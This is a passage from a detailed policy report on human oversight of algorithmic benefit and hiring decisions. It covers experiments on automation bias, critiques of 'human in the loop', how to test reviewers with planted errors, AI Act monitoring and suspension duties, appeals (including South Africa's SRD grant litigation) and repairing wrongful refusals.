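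The researchers trained two kinds of model on these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. Of the professionals, 460 decided without a model, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's grades. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and could earn more by choosing well. The researchers showed those with a model how each characteristic had affected the grade and told them whether their model used gender and nationality.

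The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. They followed the fair and generic models equally often. Neither kind of model helped them choose better:

| Average result of the chosen applicants | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Banking: points if they had always followed the model | – | 115 | 120 |
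| Hiring: correct sums | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Hiring: correct sums if they had always followed the model | – | 61 | 65 |

The recommendations still influenced whom the professionals chose. Those with a generic model chose Italians less often. Without a model, professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with a fair model, while with a generic model male professionals came to favour male applicants. According to the study's summary, the generic model introduced a bias against women more broadly, but in the detailed results the reversal is clearest among male professionals. The fair model did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants.

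People who used a generic model rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. The professionals' statements about how much they relied on the model also did not predict how often they followed it. An office therefore cannot replace a test with a staff survey.

The EU Policy Lab's news summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people were just as likely to follow either kind of model, but leaves out how rarely they followed either. A reader could easily conclude that the professionals deferred to the models. The researchers' earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the opposite problem, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject advice that would have helped them.

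The experiment has limits as evidence about public authorities. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor stand-in for a job, and some participants questioned the choice of characteristics and how the screen presented the advice. The models were trained on the results of the same 528 people they were used to assess, so their advantage over the professionals is probably overstated. The researchers measured discrimination and earnings, but they did not plant errors and count how many the professionals found.

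The EDPS seems to be referring to this study when it says that some 1,400 professionals put their company's interests before fairness. If so, the claim is based on follow-up interviews with 13 participants, not on the choices of all 1,411.

### Why the findings conflict

Other research has found that reviewers can trust a system too much. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It also cites evidence of too little trust, from American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial.

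The type of task may explain some of the difference. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports that people rely too much or too little on algorithms depending on whether they see a task as objective or subjective. People may see comparing two faces as work for a machine, whereas most managers think they can judge an applicant themselves. Benefits officials do both kinds of task, since they check income figures and decide whether someone's hardship is exceptional.

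People also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose experiments in the Netherlands included civil servants, on "selective adherence", the tendency to give more weight to outputs that confirm one's biases. They also cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers were more likely to follow AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. An official who distrusts self-employed people might accept every low score the system gives them and question every high one, yet her average level of agreement with the system could look normal.

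A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creative ones. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people, and to improve it when the AI was not.

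The comparison does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose officials alone get 80% of files right, the system alone gets 90% right and the two together get 86% right. The combination is worse than the system alone but better than officials alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the office can only choose between officials alone and officials with the system, so it should use the system.

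Experiments have also begun to cover language models. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI models that preferred candidates of certain races. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for subconscious bias. That reduction is useful for a short exercise, but hardly enough to make a biased model safe.

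A housing office cannot use any of these studies to estimate how often its own reviewers catch the system's errors, because the studies tested other people on other tasks. The results also vary too much for an average to be very useful.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches:

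- **Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means**, as the GDPR does.
- **Fourteen emphasise discretion**, so officials must be free to depart from the algorithm.
- **Seven require "meaningful" human input**, among them the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines.

He argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything, at least if courts read the law literally. Discretion does not help much when it is used badly, and in many experiments people rejected accurate recommendations and accepted inaccurate ones. Policies on meaningful oversight typically call for the official to have authority to disagree, to understand the system and to consider all relevant information. Many judges already have this authority and use it in harmful ways. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations,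 and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green also considers the task itself unreasonable. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. This is a serious problem if the official has only the system's data, but less so if she can find out more, for example by phoning the applicant and learning that the applicant's employer never paid the wages shown on the payslips.

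He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then, when critics point to its errors, present the same staff as the safeguard. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but also described it as merely a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, leaders can blame the official who accepted the output, although they chose the system. Even perfect reviewers would not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance, and would only make it easier to defend.

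Green proposes a two-stage process of "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms run without people or banning them altogether.

First, the agency must justify the system in writing. It has to show that the use should not be banned outright, as he thinks police facial recognition should be. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can rest mostly on the algorithm. In all other cases people should decide, using an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

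The agency needs experimental evidence on any combination of people and algorithm before launching it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because they are quicker to recruit, and then practitioners. The agency must also plan how it will monitor its staff's use of the algorithm after launch.

Second, the public or a democratically accountable body must review and approve the justification before the agency may use the system. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public discussion.

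The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment resembles the written justification Green proposes, but an authority can complete it without experimental evidence and start using the system without anyone's approval. Under Green's proposal, the housing office would have to publish its test results and persuade the city council to approve the system.

His critique is narrower than its title suggests. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. The evidence he cites therefore has little bearing on an analyst who compares refusals across groups, or a manager who withdraws a system.

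### The "humanwashing" critique

*Humanwashing*, whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", applies Green's second point to language. It argues that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without disclosing what the human does or achieves.

The phrase "in the loop" suited early robotics, where sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a supervisor could be part of this circuit. A system that scores benefit applications has no comparable loop, because the decision is not normally sent back to the sources of the data. The phrase also blurs the difference between receiving information and exercising control, since a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" about a project does not usually expect you to stop it.

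The paper suggests asking anyone who uses the phrase what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. An auditor can ask these questions and still use the phrase to describe when someone can intervene, but no choice of wording will establish whether that person catches errors.

### Replies to the critics

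*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that oversight does more than catch errors, because it can also make decisions fairer through accountability and empathy. In its example, a teacher speaks to a failing student, learns that he is caring for his siblings and extends his deadlines. This helps him even if the software graded his exams correctly. The paper concludes that the AI Act only partly supports these purposes. Accountability and empathy are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that those people prevent errors.

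Poor results may also reflect poor working conditions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) reports an experiment Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. When participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm, more of them recognised the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Feedback on their past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions. People who know that a score is wrong may still not know the right result, so an office should test both skills.

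According to the opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, people in another experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite an explanation and several rounds of practice. Green considers it promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

Finally, the system would still make errors if the reviewers were removed. Even if officials catch only 30% of wrongful refusals, the applicants whose cases they correct would lose their housing support without the review. Green and Walter both acknowledge that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, in the United States, overrode many of a risk model's mistaken scores.

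Green and Walter both want evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on that oversight, so Walter is wrong to write that Green would abandon human oversight altogether. Green goes further than Walter by presuming that oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise, and by giving the public the final say. His presumption is safer for decisions about people's homes and income, because an agency can test its reviewers far more easily than an applicant can discover that her reviewer misses most errors.

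### How to run a test before launch

Suppose the invented agency with 20 reviewers wants to test how they handle cases flagged by its filter, of which about one in four is wrong. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Find files with known answers.** Two experienced officials from outside the team reassess closed cases without seeing the system's output, and a third settles disagreements. The agency should not use only cases that applicants won on appeal, because these leave out everyone who never appealed.
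2. **Select 200 wrong outputs and 600 correct ones.** The errors should be ones the system really makes, including wrongful approvals and awards that are too low. If the agency plants a refusal for someone with no income at all, nearly everyone will spot it. A "forced error" function of the kind AESIA recommends can add rare errors.
3. **Give each file to two officials at random.** One sees the system's output and the other does not. Each official assesses 40 files with the output and 40 different ones without it.
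4. **Keep to the normal pace.** Officials handle 20 files a day on their usual screens and for whole days, so the test also covers tired afternoons. They know that it is a test, but not how many outputs are wrong.
5. **Record the details.** The agency notes whether the official recognised the error, whether she reached the right result, and how long she took.

The 1,600 assessments take about 533 hours in total, or four days for each reviewer. The total is roughly a third of one reviewer's working year, which is small compared with the harm the system's errors cause.

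Testing is harder for an agency whose officials review every output. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, the test needs 10,000 files to include 200 errors. The agency can shorten the test by raising the share of wrong outputs, but officials will probably look more carefully once they notice how common errors are, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the agency should treat the result of even a realistic test as optimistic.

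The results might look like this:

| Who decides | Wrong results in 800 files |
|---|---|
| System alone | 200 |
| Officials alone | 136 |
| Officials with the system | 104 |

With the system, the officials corrected 120 of the 200 errors, a detection rate of 60%. They also changed 24 of the 600 correct outputs to wrong ones, a wrongful override rate of 4%. That left 104 errors after review, the 80 they missed and the 24 they added.

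The simplest form of Walter's proposed test compares results under human oversight with the results that would have occurred without human intervention. This would show the agency that its reviewers nearly halve the system's errors. To find out whether the system helps officials, the agency also needs the result for officials working without it. Here the system does help, though the difference between 136 and 104 errors is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

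### How precise the result is

A detection rate measured on 200 errors is an estimate. Its usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*), where *d* is the share of errors detected and *n* is the number of errors tested. If reviewers detect 60% of the 200 errors, the margin is 0.068, or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. The reviewers pass if the agency requires at least 50%, but the result is inconclusive if it requires 60%.

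The formula treats the errors as independent, but each official in this example sees ten of them. If some officials are much better than others, the real margin of error might be nine or ten points. The agency should also look at this variation, because an average of 60% could mean that one applicant's reviewer catches nine errors in ten while another's catches three.

Results for small groups are less precise. If 40 of the planted errors concern self-employed applicants and officials catch 24 of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. An agency particularly worried about these applicants should include more of their files.

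### When review creates more errors than it corrects

The agency should set its pass mark before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to declare whatever its reviewers achieved good enough. As a minimum, they should correct more errors than they create. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, this means:

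*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

A quarter of the outputs in the flagged cases are wrong. With a detection rate of 60%, reviewers therefore do more good than harm as long as they wrongly change less than 20% of the correct outputs. They changed 4%, well below that limit.

The same reviewers could introduce more errors than they correct if the agency had them check every output. Among 10,000 ordinary outputs, 200 would be wrong and the reviewers would correct 120 of them. If they still wrongly changed 4% of the other 9,800, they would create 392 new errors. They would break even only if that rate fell to about 1.2%. It might, because ordinary cases are often easier than flagged ones, but the agency cannot assume that it would.

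An error count also treats all errors alike. Wrongly ending a family's housing support does more harm than overpaying by €60. The agency can give wrongful refusals more weight, provided it decides the weight beforehand and publishes it.

### Why the override rate is not enough

An authority that has never tested its reviewers may instead cite its override rate as evidence that they catch errors. As with Spain's VioGén system, a rate of 5% is consistent with reviewers correcting every error or none. In the notation above, the rate equals *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *w*, so the rate alone does not determine *d* or *w*. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers who correct 30 of them and wrongly change 20 correct outputs also have a 5% override rate, but leave 40 wrong results.

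A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch the system's errors either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals rejected nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, but they made no better choices than colleagues who had no model.

### What to do if the test fails

An agency whose reviewers miss too many errors has several options, and the comparison between officials and system helps it choose.

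The agency can improve the conditions and test again, for example by allowing more time, hiding the score until officials have recorded their own view, or giving them feedback after each practice file. To find out which change helps, it should randomly assign officials to the old and new arrangements. With 200 errors in each group, a rise from 60% to 70% in the share caught would only just exceed the margin of error of about nine points, so the agency should not expect to detect small improvements. It also needs fresh files, because officials may remember the old ones.

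If the errors are concentrated in one group, the agency can stop using the model for that group or have the supplier correct it. If officials alone make the fewest errors, they should work without the score, even if the agency has paid a lot for it.

If the system alone does best and the law allows full automation, the agency could automate these decisions and move its reviewers to complaints and unusual cases. Walter argues that the AI Act should limit or even prohibit human oversight where tests show that it makes outcomes worse. For most benefit refusals, however, the GDPR or national law will still require a person to be involved. If human review makes the results of these decisions worse and improving the reviewers' conditions does not help, the agency has to stop using the system.

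A contributor to The Parliament Magazine similarly argues that nobody should introduce a system in its current form if human oversight cannot prevent its biases. An authority should never keep an arrangement that failed and cite the reviewer as a safeguard.

### Should the AI Act require such tests?

While the Act was still a proposal, Walter called for mandatory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. He suggested including them in the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that its system meets the requirements. The article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials. The adopted Act requires effective oversight but does not explicitly require a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

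Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research. The European standard on human oversight is still in development, so it could still include a test of whether reviewers detect the system's errors.

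The provider should test the design, and the deployer should repeat a smaller test with its own staff and caseload. The provider of the housing model can show that trained officials notice wrong scores on its screens when they have 20 minutes per file, but it cannot know that a city will later allow them five. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise want to test the decisions that people make with an AI system as well as the system itself. They suggest studying oversight in the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

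The main objection is that small towns lack the staff for such a test. A town may have two reviewers and no statistician, and the reviewers would need weeks to assess 1,600 files. Several towns that use the same model could share one set of test files and pool their results, as long as they keep the files secret from the officials who will take the test. Each town would learn little about its own two reviewers, but together the towns could find out whether reviewers in this position can oversee the system at all.

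Even without a legal duty to test reviewers, an authority can require the supplier to provide a test environment and withhold final payment until reviewers reach an agreed detection rate. It can also report that rate, with its margin of error and the share of wrongful overrides, in its fundamental rights impact assessment.

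## Monitoring the system, stopping it and correcting decisions

A test before launch gives an agency a detection rate for one version of the system and one group of reviewers. That rate may no longer hold once the supplier updates the model, experienced officials leave, or a new law brings in applicants unlike those in the old files. The agency has to keep measuring, and it should decide beforehand what it will do if the figures get worse.

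### What to watch each month

The invented agency with 20 reviewers should expect them to override about 18% of flagged outputs, based on its test results. If the rate later falls to 10%, the supplier may have improved the model, leaving less to correct, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the outputs.

When reviewers correct fewer outputs, planted errors can show whether the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking properly. The agency copies closed files with known wrong outputs, changes the names and puts two a week into each reviewer's ordinary queue. The software blocks any letter or payment from these files, so no real applicant is affected. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags. Twenty reviewers receive about 170 planted errors a month, enough to estimate their overall detection rate to within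 seven or eight percentage points. If they still catch 60%, as they did in the earlier test, the model has probably improved, but a rate of 30% means they have stopped checking properly. Each reviewer sees only eight or nine planted errors a month, which is too few to assess individual performance.

The table shows the patterns that common failures are likely to produce. The last row describes an improvement that can look like a failure if the agency watches only one figure.

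| What has happened | Time per case | Overrides | Planted errors caught | Reversals on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop checking | Falls | Fall for most reviewers | Fall | Rise months later |
| An update makes the model worse | Steady or rises | Jump for everyone in the same week | Steady | Rise months later |
| The model misjudges one group, and reviewers miss it | Steady | Normal for that group | Low for that group | Rise for that group |
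| One reviewer treats some applicants unfairly | Often steady | Differ from her colleagues' | Often normal | Cluster among her decisions |
| The model improves | Steady | Fall | Steady | Fall |

Comparing reviewers works only if the software distributes files at random. Otherwise the official who handles most of the self-employed applicants will look like an outlier because of her caseload.

Reversals on appeal come too late to serve as a warning, since an appeal body may not overturn a January refusal until September. They are still useful because they reveal errors that both the system and the reviewer missed.

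### When to investigate and when to stop

The agency should write down its thresholds before launch and name the person who must act on them. It might set these:

- **Investigate within a week** if reviewers catch fewer than 50% of the planted errors in a month, if the override rate leaves the range from 12% to 24%, if the typical review takes less than ten minutes, or if one group wins appeals twice as often as others.
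- **Suspend the system for the affected cases** once staff confirm a fault that can recur and leads to wrongful refusals or debts. One confirmed case is enough, because the next applicant with the same circumstances will suffer the same error.
- **Suspend the system altogether** if staff cannot establish within a week which cases the fault affects.

This agency needs a plan for suspending the system, because it makes about 19,000 decisions a week and its reviewers can handle about 1,850. If it switched the system off, more than 17,000 people a week would join a queue. The agency could return to the previous version of the model if that version did not have the fault. It could also continue existing payments, issue clear approvals and hold back only refusals and repayment demands. New applicants in urgent need would get a provisional payment.

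The agency should not rely on the system to flag cases it cannot handle. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway, unless its designers gave it a way to hand over control. An automatic stop is simple to add. For example, whenever the daily share of refusals doubles, the software could hold them all until the duty manager releases them.

### The AI Act's duties in operation

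Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to consider, even without proof of a fault, that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

The Act sets no figure for this, so the agency's own thresholds matter. If its monthly report showed in May that refusals of self-employed applicants had doubled, and the agency did not suspend the model until November, the report would be evidence against the agency. Choosing not to measure would not be safer, because monitoring is itself a duty.

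When a "serious incident" occurs, the deployer must also immediately inform first the provider and then the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A model that unlawfully discriminates against an ethnic group could therefore cause one without injuring anyone. The provider generally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, and less time after a death. The provider must also monitor its systems after sale and correct or withdraw any that do not comply.

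Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. The contract should therefore guarantee the agency access to logs on the supplier's servers. Six months is too short for many disputes about benefits, so where data protection law permits, the agency should keep the records of a decision until nobody can challenge or reopen it.

### Proving that a person assessed the case

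If a refused applicant claims in court that nobody read her file, the office may produce an untampered log showing that an official clicked "confirm" at 10:14. The log proves that the official clicked, but not that anyone read the file.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines when records of AI agents' activity can establish yes-or-no facts about particular events, such as whether protected data left an organisation. A record must label events in the terms the law uses and capture the relation between them on which the answer depends. To find out whether a person could have intervened, for instance, a court needs to know whether she had the authority at that moment and enough time to use it.

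It is easier to tell whether she could intervene than whether she assessed the case, but the same reasoning helps with both questions. The table applies that reasoning to the housing office.

| Question for the court | What an ordinary log shows | What the record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Could the official change the result? | She clicked "confirm" at 10:14. | Her power to overrule the score that day, and the deadline for stopping the letter |
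| Did she consult the evidence? | She had the file open for 12 minutes. | The documents she opened, each linked to the statutory condition it concerns |
| Did she form a view of her own? | Her decision matched the score. | Her provisional view, when she entered it, and when the score appeared |
| Did her decision settle the outcome? | The office sent a letter at 11:00. | A link from her decision to that letter and to the payment |

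Even this record cannot show that she thought about what she opened. Her written reasons are better evidence. If she wrote that an insolvency notice proves the March wages never arrived, she used a fact that was not in the score, and the court can check that fact against the file.

Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary, since someone can label events falsely and a complete record can document a bad decision. The paper proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from a plain log, a log with relations, and a fully labelled record. It reports no results yet, and Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if existing records already had both features. Storing more clicks will not help, so the practical lesson for an office buying software is to draft the questions a court would ask and require the supplier to demonstrate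 that the records can be used to answer them.

### What an affected person can do

An applicant first has to know that a system was involved. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Since it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

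The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that the company behind the check must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

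The credit company had invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company doing so must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. A supplier to a public authority therefore cannot refuse access simply by calling its model confidential.

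Article 86 matters most where this GDPR right may not apply because an official really made the decision. A good letter to a self-employed plumber would say that a model scored his application at 17, mainly because of a gap between invoices, and that an official then refused it because his average income exceeded the limit. It would show the calculation and the income at which he would have qualified. Explaining only the score would be inadequate, because a low score is not a legal ground for refusal.

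The letter should also give the phone number of someone who can reopen the case. The GDPR guarantees human intervention only when a decision is solely automated, but an office can offer it to everyone. Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority.

### Appeals as a substitute for earlier review

An office short of reviewers may correct far fewer mistakes if it lets the system refuse people and relies on appeals. Suppose the system wrongly refuses payments to 1,000 people. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would correct 600 refusals before the letters go out. If the office relies on appeals, and 10% of the 1,000 appeal and 70% of those succeed, it would correct 70. About 86% would have to appeal to match the reviewers' result, and they would still wait months for their money.

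South Africa's experience shows that appeals can fail even when many people use them. Since 2020 the country has paid a Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, to poor adults of working age. Software checks applicants against government databases, such as tax and student-aid records, and checks with banks how much money reached their accounts that month. Deposits above R624 led to a refusal. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that such a deposit could be a loan or someone else's money. The software applies fixed rules, as Robodebt did, so the EU would probably not classify it as AI.

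The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025) declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He held that the fully automated bank check was unfair and unreasonable and violated the rights to equality and social security. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, yet the government kept using them. He also found that the government used these barriers to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

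The National Treasury had defended the checks as protection against fraud in a scheme for millions of people, and said that appeals would mitigate wrongful refusals. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so someone refused because of a neighbour's loan could not submit a letter from the neighbour. The government conceded that the procedure was too narrow. Twala struck out the ban and added that even a broader appeal would come too late for people in this position.

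According to George Herald's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* (2024), about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals succeeded. An agency cannot conclude from so few reversals that nearly all its refusals were right, because an appeal that repeats a flawed check on the same data will usually confirm the result. In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants called a 99% rejection rate a "massive red flag" and put the databases' error rate at 33%. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but the ban on new evidence makes the applicants' reading of the rejections more plausible than the view that nearly all the refusals were right.

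Obstacles also favour people with more resources. People could apply only online and in English, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), which suggests that better-off people may get past such hurdles more easily. The same is probably true of appeals.

The High Court let the government appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*), and it may disagree with the High Court. The government has put its plan for a permanent basic income on hold until the judgment. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends an order of this kind, so applicants can wait years to benefit from a ruling in their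 favour.

As with Robodebt, officials who applied the same rule by hand would have made the same mistakes. But the judgment does show that an appeal can correct mistakes only if it allows new evidence and a fresh decision by someone who can depart from the data. For refusals that threaten someone's home or food, an authority should offer such an appeal as well as earlier review.

### Keeping responsibility where the choices were made

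Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term for cases where the nearest human protects the technology instead, by taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

The same pattern followed a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she had not designed the job, which required her to watch a car drive itself for hours.

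A benefits reviewer is in a similar position because her name is on the refusal. To keep responsibility with the people who chose and configured the system, the authority can record before launch who selected the model, who set the score for automatic approval and who fixed the number of files per day, and have each of them sign for that choice. After a failure, investigators examine these choices first, and examine the reviewer's conduct only once they have established that she had the power, information and time to prevent the error. The department that chose the system pays compensation from its own budget. A reviewer who knowingly refuses an eligible applicant remains responsible.

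When no official checks the system's output before a decision is made, the applicant can be blamed for a wrong decision. In the South African case, the government expected applicants to keep their details up to date in its own databases, which Twala called absurd.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starts from the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies make the same assumption about politicians, which is why they hold elections and let courts review what governments do. Laux derives six principles from this tradition. The housing office could put them into practice as follows:

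- **Justification:** the office publishes its reason for relying on reviewers, with their measured detection rate.
- **Periodical mandates:** a reviewer's assignment ends after two years, and she must pass a new test on planted errors before the office renews it.
- **Collective decisions:** three people, including one from outside the office, decide whether to resume scoring after a suspension.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the team that configures the model may not select the planted errors or calculate the detection rate.
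- **Justiciability and accountability:** applicants can challenge the reviewer's decision before an independent body, and she has to give reasons that this body can examine.
- **Transparency:** the office publishes overrides, reversals and suspensions every quarter, by group where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy.

Safeguards based on distrust have drawbacks. Fixed terms can remove a reviewer just as she has become good at the work, and an official who feels watched may write defensive notes instead of phoning the applicant. An office with limited money should start by separating the team that runs the model from the people who measure errors, because this costs little and the other figures are hard to believe without it.

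### Repairing every similar decision

When the plumber wins his appeal, the office has corrected one refusal. If the model treated a gap between invoices as lost work, it has probably done the same to others, and most of them did not appeal. The office can find them in six steps:

1. **Stop further harm.** Hold new refusals with the same feature, and stop collecting any debts that may rest on the error.
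2. **Describe the error as a search.** Here it might be every refused self-employed applicant with more than 30 days between two invoices.
3. **Find out when it began.** The log of model versions and data changes shows how far back to search.
4. **Run the corrected system on the stored data.** Cases in which the score changes substantially go to the front of the queue.
5. **Have officials reassess the cases without the old score.** If the search finds 600 refusals, this takes 200 hours at 20 minutes each.
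6. **Check what the search missed.** If officials examine 300 randomly chosen refusals outside the search and find no case of the error, it probably affects fewer than one in a hundred of them.

The office should then pay the arrears without waiting for people to apply, and tell any other authority that received the wrong data. Arrears may still be payable after the deadline for appeals has passed. Under section 44 of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code, authorities must withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone social benefits even after it has become final, and they generally pay arrears for up to four years.

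A court victory does not always lead to such a repair. The South African order invalidates the checks but does not require the agency to reassess the people it had already refused. An authority that loses a test case should look for the other people affected itself, since it holds the data and the refused applicants do not know about each other.

Finally, the office has to correct the outcomes in the closed files before the supplier trains a new model on those files. Otherwise the new model will reproduce the refusals that the office has withdrawn.
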